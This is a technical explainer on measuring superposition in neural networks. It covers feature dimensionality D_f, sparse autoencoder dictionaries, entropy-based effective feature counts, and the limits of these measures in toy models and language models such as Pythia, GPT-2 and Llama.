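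Their table of summed capacities does not give the number of neurons, but one of the averages is 16.87. The total for 16 neurons cannot exceed 16, so the networks in that row must have had 32. The next table assumes 32 neurons for every row and compares the results with the approximate total for C random unit vectors, C / (1 + (C − 1)/m).

| Clauses | Original network, 8 neurons | Random directions, 8 dimensions | Split by clause | Split at random | Random directions, 32 dimensions |
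|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.90 | 2.40 | 2.74 | 2.78 | 2.82 |
| 8 | 3.94 | 4.27 | 6.98 | 6.85 | 6.56 |
| 15 | 5.58 | 5.45 | 10.79 | 10.90 | 10.43 |
| 32 | 7.70 | 6.56 | 16.87 | 13.80 | 16.25 |

Splitting the neurons raised the total in every row, which Kong and colleagues take as direct evidence of less interference. The clauses do interfere less, but most of the increase seems to come from the extra dimensions rather than a better arrangement of the features, since the totals for the split networks are close to those for random directions in 32 dimensions.

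The total also doesn't capture everything that affects accuracy. Except in the last row, it hardly depends on how Kong and colleagues divided the connections, yet networks split by clause were consistently more accurate than those split at random. In one example with eight clauses and twofold splitting, the original network classified 78.7 percent of test inputs correctly, the randomly split network 88.7 percent, and the network split by clause 99.4 percent.

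Kong and colleagues then turned to image classification, where they had no list of clauses, so they measured the similarity between neurons' weight vectors instead of the capacity of features.

### Estimating the features with a sparse autoencoder

For a network trained on real data, the usual approach is to estimate the feature vectors from its activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that rewrites each hidden vector h as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

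z = ReLU(W_enc h + b)

h′ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_N d_N

Training adjusts the matrix W_enc, the bias b and the directions d_i to reduce

‖h − h′‖² + λ Σ_i |z_i|.

The left-hand term penalizes reconstruction errors. The right-hand term penalizes activity, so most of the z_i are zero for any given input. A direction d_i and its activation z_i together form a latent, and the N directions form the dictionary. N is usually at least several times the width. The 34 million candidate directions that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet form such a dictionary.

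*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early paper on the method, reported that the directions found by sparse autoencoders scored higher than those from comparable methods on an automated measure of interpretability. It also mentioned the "ambitious dream" of a complete list of a model's features, which is needed to compute D_f.

We can compute D_f for any layer by using the dictionary directions in place of the feature vectors. This is easy even for a large dictionary because it requires only the m-by-m frame operator, and Ivanov and colleagues point out that their version of the formula works for any weight matrix. As of December 2026, no study appears to have reported D_f for a language model's dictionary, but the formula suggests what to expect.

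D_f depends on the lengths of the direction vectors, which a dictionary does not determine. If we double d_i and halve z_i, the reconstruction stays the same. A common solution, which *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) also adopts, is to scale every direction to length 1, but D_f then no longer reflects how strongly the layer represents each feature. We could instead multiply each unit direction by the typical activation of its latent, which can give very different results. For example, two directions 60 degrees apart each have a D_f of 0.8 at length 1. If one latent is typically ten times as active as the other, D_f becomes 0.998 for the more active latent and 0.04 for the other.

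### The effect of dictionary size

The researcher chooses N, and N largely determines D_f. The mean can be at most m/N, and for random directions of length 1,

D_f ≈ 1 / (1 + N/m).

A dictionary of 24,576 latents for a layer of width 768 has 32 latents per dimension, so the mean D_f can be at most 1/32, or 0.031. Random directions would give 1/33, or 0.030, and with twice as many latents they would give 0.015. We can therefore infer the dictionary's size from a mean of 0.03, but almost nothing about the network.

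The values for single latents can be more informative when compared with this baseline. If the directions in the dictionary of 24,576 latents were random, nearly all values would fall between 0.0295 and 0.0311. A latent with a value well outside this range has a direction that is either more crowded or less crowded than expected by chance.

Even so, close neighbors have a small effect on D_f. If a latent has ten neighbors whose directions each have a dot product of 0.9 with its own, they add 8.1 to a denominator that is already about 33, so D_f falls from 0.030 to 0.024. The same ten neighbors would lower the score of an otherwise isolated feature from 1 to 0.11. In a large dictionary, most of the denominator comes from thousands of slight overlaps rather than the few large ones, although the large ones are more likely to cause confusion between particular features.

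Real dictionaries contain groups of similar directions. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) grouped the directions in published dictionaries for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. For Mistral, it linked any two directions with a dot product of at least 0.5. Random directions would practically never be that close, since their typical dot product at a width of 768 is 0.036. Among groups of more than three directions, the median ratio of directions to the dimensions needed to explain 80 percent of the group's variance was 1.67 in Mistral and 2.18 in GPT-2.

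A group like this can have several causes, all of which give a low D_f. The autoencoder may have split one feature of the network into several latents, in which case the low D_f comes from the dictionary. Or the network may have placed several features close together, for which Ivanov and colleagues distinguish two reasons. Unrelated features that rarely occur together, such as marine biology and abstract algebra, can share dimensions to save space. Related features, such as the days of the week, may share them because their arrangement carries information.

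Changing the size of the dictionary also changes which features are in it. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents for GPT-2. Many latents in the larger dictionary had a close match in the smaller one, but 657 did not. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and its dot product with the nearest latents in the smaller dictionary was only about 0.3. The smaller autoencoder reconstructed activations considerably worse on inputs where such latents were active, so the larger dictionary included features that the smaller one lacked.

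D_f would still tend to fall for latents that occur in both dictionaries, because the baseline for random directions drops from 1/2 to 1/3 between these two sizes, although the network is the same. A matching direction also doesn't guarantee a matching feature. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* proves that latents from two dictionaries can have identical directions but an activation similarity of zero, or perpendicular directions but perfectly similar activations, even if both autoencoders reconstruct the hidden vectors exactly.

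Dictionary sizes vary widely. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) used dictionaries of 16,384 to 1,048,576 latents for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a language model with a width of 2,304. Random directions would have a D_f of 0.12 in the smallest dictionary and 0.002 in the largest. Removing unimportant latents doesn't solve the problem, because the result would then depend on the threshold for importance as well as on the dictionary. In the smallest dictionary, 328 latents had an estimated causal effect above a fixed threshold, compared with 1,427 in the largest. Both counts are below the width, so every latent in either set could in principle have a whole dimension.

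### Counting effective features from activations

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, took a different approach. They ignore the directions in the dictionary and use only how active the latents are. For each latent, they add up its activations over many inputs s and divide by the total for all latents:

p_i = Σ_s |z_i(s)| / Σ_j Σ_s |z_j(s)|.

The number of effective features is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of these shares:

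n_eff = exp( −Σ_i p_i ln p_i ).

If k latents are equally active and the rest are always inactive, n_eff is k. Four latents with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.6 effective features. Dividing n_eff by the width gives the measure of superposition. For five equally active features in a plane, this measure is 5/2, the reciprocal of the dimensionality each feature would have in a regular pentagon.

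It seems safer to treat n_eff as an index of how many latents account for most of the activity than as a minimum number of neurons. Bereska and colleagues interpret it as the smallest number of neurons that could encode the features without interference, but four features need four perpendicular directions to avoid interference, however rarely three of them are active, so 2.6 would not be enough. They also advise using n_eff to compare networks and not as a literal count.

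They tested the measure on 100 ReLU output models with 20 features, five neurons and a wide range of sparsities. For each model, they calculated a reference value from the weights, which contain the true feature vectors. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 40 latents on the activations and calculated the measure again without the model's weights. The two sets of values had a correlation of 0.94.

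For comparison, they used the sum of the squared vector lengths divided by the width, which is the inverse of the dimensions per feature. It worked equally well on the true feature vectors, but on the autoencoders' weights it gave values between 0.1 and 0.7 where they expected 1 to 4. Scaling the directions to length 1 would not have helped, because the sum would then equal the number of latents. The test shows that the entropy measure still mostly works when estimated features replace the true ones, but not that the reference value is the right number of features. The correlation could also be high even if all the counts were too high or too low.

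The entropy measure should depend less on dictionary size than D_f does. A rarely active latent adds little to the entropy but adds its full squared projection to the denominators of D_f. Bereska and colleagues checked this on networks with 64 hidden neurons, varying the dictionary size from half to 16 times that width. The count leveled off when the sparsity penalty λ was at least 0.1. With a penalty of 0.01 it kept growing, which they attribute to the autoencoder splitting features. Splitting a latent with share p into two equally active halves multiplies n_eff by 2^p, so splitting every latent this way doubles the count.

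They also studied transformers that carry out simple programs, where features should be active too often for superposition to be useful. The feature count was about 12 for reversing a sequence and 10 for sorting one. When they compressed the networks below roughly that many dimensions, accuracy eventually collapsed and the count never rose above one feature per neuron.

### Results from the entropy measure

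Bereska and colleagues measured only one language model, Pythia-70M, which is small and has a width of 512. They used existing dictionaries of 32,768 latents for each part of each layer. The number of effective features rose in the early layers, peaked in the second of the six multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), fell in the middle layers and rose again before a final drop. MLPs had the highest counts and attention outputs the lowest. The size of the peak is uncertain, because the paper gives 5,600 effective features in its text and 10,000, or about 20 per neuron, in a figure caption. Bereska and colleagues note that estimates of intrinsic dimension also peak in early to middle layers. This is limited support, because Schulte and Rügamer proved that the usual estimates cannot be measuring the true intrinsic dimension.

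In one experiment, run with a single random seed, a small network learned addition modulo 53 from 40 percent of all possible pairs. Networks trained on such tasks often memorize the training pairs long before they can solve new ones. The number of effective features dropped sharply when the network began to generalize, which fits the idea that it replaced many stored answers with a more compact rule.

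Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, reduced the number of effective features by up to half. Bereska and colleagues suggest that each feature then has to occupy several neurons as a safeguard, which leaves room for fewer features. The reduction was sharpest in narrow networks, which fits this explanation. But accuracy also fell, so the networks may never have learned some of the missing features.

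Bereska and colleagues mainly studied adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that overlapping features make networks easier to attack, so adversarial training should reduce superposition. Bereska and colleagues found that the number of effective features rose to as much as twice its original value in classifiers that distinguished two kinds of image, but fell by up to 60 percent in those with ten classes. Narrow networks tended to lose features and wide ones to gain them. In ResNet-18, a deeper image classifier, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features while the late layers gained up to four times as many.

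They conclude that a network with spare capacity adds features to resist adversarial attacks, while one without it has to drop some. Some networks did not fit this pattern: mild adversarial training raised their feature count, but stronger training lowered it below its starting value, and they have no explanation for this. The measure also ignores the angles between features, so when the count rises but stays below the width, it cannot show whether the added features overlap with existing ones or occupy previously unused dimensions.

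## What the measures leave out

Unlike the count of effective features, D_f accounts for the angles between feature vectors, but it reduces them to one number per feature. That number does not show the length of the feature's vector, whether an overlap is positive or negative, how often the overlapping features occur together, or how related features are arranged. It also does not show whether the network uses the feature's direction.

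### Positive and negative overlap

Two unit vectors 60 degrees apart have the same D_f, 0.8, as two that are 120 degrees apart, although their dot products are 1/2 and −1/2. But the ReLU output model gives different results for the two arrangements. Suppose only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, and the biases are zero. At 120 degrees the readings are 1 and −1/2, and the ReLU changes the −1/2 to 0, which is correct. At 60 degrees the readings are 1 and 1/2, and the ReLU leaves the incorrect 1/2 unchanged.

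A negative bias can remove the false reading, but only by moving the error from the absent feature to the present one. If both vectors have a squared length of 2 and both biases are −1, a feature at full strength gives the correct outputs, 1 and 0. But at half strength, its own output is 2 × 1/2 − 1 = 0, so the network misses it. Averaged over strengths from 0 to 1, the squared error on inputs with one active feature is 1/12 with or without this bias. At 120 degrees there is no error even without a bias, which is why the networks that Elhage and colleagues trained tended to have negative interference whenever possible.

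Identical vectors can even have a lower loss than an antipodal pair. Shi and colleagues describe a calculation by Tom McGrath for two features in one dimension without biases. When both features are important and often active, their vectors can align, each with a length of about 1/√2, so that each output is the average of the two strengths. D_f is then 1/2, the same as for an antipodal pair. If the features are equally important, the loss equals that of keeping one feature and replacing the other with its mean, so the antipodal pair is again better only if each feature is active less than 4/7 of the time. When both features are always active, the identical vectors have a quarter of the antipodal pair's loss.

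One possible repair is to count only the positive overlaps:

‖w_i‖² / ( ‖w_i‖² + Σ_{j≠i} max(0, ŵ_i · w_j)² ).

Counting only positive overlap gives two features a dimensionality of 0.8 each at 60 degrees and 1 each at 120 degrees. In the pentagon it gives each feature 0.84 instead of 0.4, because most of the overlap there is negative. But the three features in a triangle each get 1, for a total of 3 in a plane, so we can no longer interpret the measure as a share of the dimensions. Ignoring negative overlap is harmless only while the feature we are reading is absent. If both features in the 120-degree pair are active at strength 1, both readings fall to 1/2. It seems better to keep D_f and report the squared positive and negative projections separately alongside it.

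### Features that occur together

A ReLU readout of an antipodal pair goes wrong only when both features are active. If they never occur together, it is always right, but D_f is still 1/2. (Features that never occur together can still do harm if their overlap is positive, since each then causes false readings of the other.)

To take account of how strongly and how often each feature is active, we can weight the squared projections:

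v_i ‖w_i‖² / Σ_j v_j (ŵ_i · w_j)².

Here v_j is the variance of feature j. For a rare feature, v_j is roughly the probability that the feature is active times its average squared strength when active. If the two features of an antipodal pair have the same strength when active, but one is active in 10 percent of inputs and the other in 1 percent, their weighted values are about 0.9 and 0.1.

For uncorrelated features, the weighted measure equals the squared correlation between a feature and its reading through Wᵀ, even when the variances differ. The weighted values still sum to at most the width, because they are the ordinary dimensionalities of the rescaled vectors √v_j w_j.

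These weights describe each feature separately, so they do not show which features occur together. For that we need the covariances c_jk between features, where c_jj is the variance v_j. The squared correlation then becomes

ρ_i² = ( Σ_j (w_i · w_j) c_ij )² / ( c_ii Σ_j Σ_k (w_i · w_j)(w_i · w_k) c_jk ).

When the measure includes covariances, the sign of an overlap matters. If two features have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, the measure is 0.89 for unit vectors at 60 degrees and 0.75 for unit vectors at 120 degrees. The positive overlap helps here because each feature is evidence for the other. But the measure still describes linear readout. For the antipodal pair whose features never occur together, including covariances raises it only from 0.5 to 0.53, although a ReLU readout has no error.

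Correlated features can supply most of one another's signal. Suppose that twelve features, one per month, form a circle in a plane, each with a squared length of 1/6. Each D_f is 1/6. Suppose also that the strengths, measured from their averages, always follow a single smooth wave around the year, which can vary in height and timing. Two numbers describe such a wave, so the plane holds all the information, and Wᵀ restores all twelve strengths exactly. In this situation, as Prieto and colleagues show, the interference on feature i is

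(1 − ‖w_i‖²) x_i.

Five sixths of each correct reading therefore comes from the other months, and D_f counts all of it as crowding.

The effect also appears in real text, though less cleanly. In the networks that Prieto and colleagues trained on Wikipedia, a linear decoder explained 98 percent of the variance of the month features, although none of the months had perpendicular vectors. The networks reconstructed "Beatles" very poorly when it was the only word in the input, but the surrounding words improved its reconstruction in 81 percent of the test passages that contained it.

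Correlation can also make features merge without changing D_f. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on three pairs of features, where the two features in each pair always occurred together. When the features were rare, the six vectors formed a hexagon. As they became more frequent, the pairs merged one after another into single directions. In a regular hexagon, D_f is 1/3 for each feature. If the three merged pairs form a triangle, D_f is still 1/3, but the network no longer represents the two features in a pair separately.

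### Features with more than one dimension

If the seven days of the week form a regular heptagon in a plane, each has a D_f of 2/7. The days need both dimensions because a position on a circle takes two coordinates to describe, but the low D_f makes them look crowded. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reported that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles when they add days or months. The order of the days would matter for this addition, but shuffling them around the heptagon would leave every D_f at 2/7.

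The dimensionality also depends on what we count as a feature. If we describe the same plane by two features, the sine and cosine of the position on the circle, each has a dimensionality of 1. Prieto and colleagues call such features "value-coding" because they represent a quantity, whereas "presence-coding" features represent whether something is there.

They trained one network to predict the direction from one American city to another. Among the 1,000 largest cities, linear readouts of its representations explained 98 percent of the variance in the coordinates of cities held out from fitting. Keeping only the coordinate directions in the representations lowered the network's accuracy from 98 to 93 percent, while removing them lowered it to 22 percent. If we counted every city as a feature, the average dimensionality within those two directions could be at most 0.002. But the network mostly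 needs two features, latitude and longitude, and each could have its own dimension.

We can extend D_f to a group of features by replacing the single direction with the subspace that the group spans. If P projects onto this subspace, the group's share of it is

Σ_{j in group} ‖w_j‖² / Σ_j ‖P w_j‖².

For a group of one feature, this equals D_f. For the seven days of the week, it is 1 if no other feature has a component in their plane, and 7/8 if one unrelated feature is a unit vector in that plane.

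The group's share doesn't show whether features share dimensions to save space, which Ivanov and colleagues call "incidental interference", or to represent a relationship between them ("structural interference"). An antipodal pair has a group share of 1 whether its features are unrelated, like marine biology and abstract algebra, or related, like heads and tails.

The spectral measure of Ivanov and colleagues helps to find the groups. It records how a feature's squared length is distributed over the eigenvalues of the frame operator, whereas D_f uses only the average of this distribution. For example, a unit vector has a D_f of 1/2 if it lies entirely in directions with eigenvalue 2, or if half its squared length lies in directions with eigenvalue 1 and half in directions with eigenvalue 3. D_f therefore doesn't show that the first vector can interfere only with features that have some length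 in the eigenvalue-2 directions, while the second can interfere with features from two separate parts of the space.

Sometimes the eigenvalues also identify the shape. If the features in a group form a tight frame and outnumber the group's dimensions by one, they must form a triangle, a tetrahedron or the equivalent in higher dimensions. But three unrelated features in a triangle have the same eigenvalues as features for rock, paper and scissors, so the spectral measure doesn't show why features share a space. Ivanov and colleagues add that the measure describes interference completely only if each feature lies in the eigenspace of a single eigenvalue, which nobody has measured directly in real networks.

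To find the reason for an arrangement of features, we need evidence from the data or the network's behavior. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the arrangement matches how often the features occur together. The circle of months in their networks does, but the map of cities must come from the task, because no two cities were correlated in the training data.

Behavioral tests have complicated the weekday example. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, fitted a smooth curve through the average hidden vectors of the seven days, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved the hidden vector along the curve in an early layer, the output changed little near each day and quickly in between. Moving it halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for an event by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large step off the curve changed it by one to two hours.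 When a prompt expressed uncertainty between two days, the hidden vector moved toward the center of the circle rather than into the gap between them.

On this evidence, the weekdays behave more like seven separate states than like positions on a continuous circle. Treating them as seven features may therefore be reasonable, although D_f still leaves out their order. Gupta and colleagues tested only weekdays, which are already discrete, so a continuous property such as color could behave differently.

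### Whether the network uses a direction

Shi and colleagues point out that D_f does not establish that the network causally uses a feature, or even how accurately a decoder can recover it. Suppose that a layer has two features on perpendicular axes, and that all the weights leading out of the layer are zero along the second axis. Both features have a D_f of 1, but deleting the second does not change the output. Claiming that the network uses a feature requires changing the feature and measuring the effect. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claims about features, from the feature being present in the hidden vector to an explanation that predicts how the network will behave in new situations.

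For example, Gupta and colleagues cite later evidence that a model can represent a cyclic concept on a circle without using the circle to compute its answer.

Similarly, the directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary don't necessarily show what its latents do. Bal tested this in the July 2026 audit with the small network of width 8 that represents 22 of its 32 features. Bal trained sparse autoencoders with 128 latents on the network's hidden vectors, letting only the k most active latents contribute to each reconstruction, and matched each feature to the latent with the most similar direction, ignoring the sign. For each feature, Bal then gave the network inputs with only that feature active, set the matched latent to zero and measured the change in the output.

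Removing the matched latent had no effect for 17 of the 22 features (77 percent) in a poor autoencoder (k = 13) and for 2 (9 percent) in a good one (k = 4). In the 17 cases, the latent never activated on 500 inputs that contained the feature, so there was nothing to remove.

Bal's abstract wrongly describes the 77 percent as a share of the features that passed the usual test for a match, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. The 17 features behind that figure include poor matches, and Bal names only one of them as passing. In autoencoders of this type, only 11 percent of features passed on average. When Bal repeated the audit with stricter control over randomness, 18 features passed in the poor autoencoder, and 3 of these (17 percent) had latents with no effect. The good autoencoder again had 2 out of 22. Among features that passed, the gap between the two autoencoders was therefore much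 smaller than in the headline figures.

The good autoencoder failed on two features even though their directions matched almost perfectly. In the network, features 1 and 8 point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.9998. The autoencoder learned one latent for their shared axis. The latent's activation cannot be negative, so it responds to feature 1 but never to feature 8. Both features still count as recovered because the matching ignores signs. The same problem caused the other failure in the good autoencoder and all three in the repeated audit of the poor one. A better autoencoder would not solve this, since it would only learn the shared axis more precisely.

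"No causal effect" here describes how the latent responds and doesn't show whether the network uses the feature. When Bal pushed the hidden vector opposite to the latent's direction, the output for feature 8 rose 310 times as much as the other outputs changed on average. Someone monitoring that latent would never notice feature 8, but could still turn the feature on by pushing opposite to the latent's direction. Looking for a latent that matches two features with opposite signs is an easy way to spot such cases in advance. Checking whether a latent ever becomes active when its feature is present also takes much less computation than testing the latent's effect on the output.

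Bal, the only author, draws the main results from one toy network, with one training run per autoencoder in the repeated audit. In a small check on GPT-2, Bal compared 83 concepts with a published dictionary for one layer. Even with the threshold lowered to 0.5, only 7 concepts had a match, and one of the 7 matched latents never activated. These numbers are too small to estimate how common the problem is in language models, but the antipodal mechanism needs only two opposite features and an encoder that blocks negative values.

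### Comparing the measures

The measures in this family take different inputs and measure different things. The right-hand column of the table gives their values for a layer of width 2 with five unit feature vectors arranged in a regular pentagon. Each of the 1,000 training examples has one active feature, and every feature is active in the same number of examples and over the same range of strengths.

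| Measure | What it needs | Question it answers | What it misses | Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D_f | All the feature vectors | How much of its direction does a feature have to itself? | Sign, co-occurrence, vector length, use by the network | 0.4 |
| D_X | The hidden vectors of all examples | How much of its direction does an example have to itself? | Private directions mixed with shared ones | 0.002 on average |
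| D_max | The hidden vectors of all examples | How far can any direction single out an example? | The strength of that direction, and whether training created it | 0.002 on average |
| Count of represented features | Feature vector lengths, or the activity of a dictionary's latents | How many features does the layer represent? | Angles between features | 5 |
| Intrinsic dimension | Distances between hidden vectors | How many coordinates describe a small region of the cloud? | Which features there are and how they share the space | 1 |

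The intrinsic dimension is 1 because every hidden vector lies on one of five lines running out from the center, and one number gives its position on that line.

Researchers estimate intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighboring points. A common method, TwoNN, divides each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbor by its distance to its nearest. One version then divides the number of points by the sum of the logarithms of these ratios. If the second neighbor is typically 10 percent farther away than the first, the estimate is about 10, and if it is 2 percent farther away, about 50. Schulte and Rügamer found that in the early layers of language models, the distances to near and far neighbors grow by similar amounts. This pushes the ratios toward 1, which explains why the estimates rise there. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*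 (2026) notes that TwoNN is also sensitive to noise at short distances, and that a newer method, GRIDE, reduces this sensitivity by using more distant neighbors.

None of the numbers in the table shows which features a network represents. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) proves that when two networks represent identical features along different directions, standard similarity scores for their hidden vectors depend on how the networks arrange the features. If two networks of width 100 represent the same 1,000 features along independent random directions, their similarity is only about 0.09 on a scale where 1 means identical. D_f would not reveal that the directions differ, since its typical value would be about 0.09 in both networks.

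D_f still has advantages over measures that fix these problems. Once we have the feature vectors, we can compute it without data, further training or experiments on the network, and we can use the bound on its total to catch mistakes such as the one in Bal's scores. If we count only positive overlaps, we lose that bound. Correcting for correlation requires the covariances of all the features, and testing causal use requires intervening on the features one at a time.

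D_f also measures linear overlap exactly. Suppose the features in the pentagon are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. Formulas from Shi and colleagues give a total squared error of 7.5 for the readout Wᵀ and 3 for the best linear readout, which multiplies each of Wᵀ's readings by 2/5. The ratio of the two errors is 5/2, or 1/D_f, and the same relationship holds for any tight frame of unit vectors with more features than dimensions.
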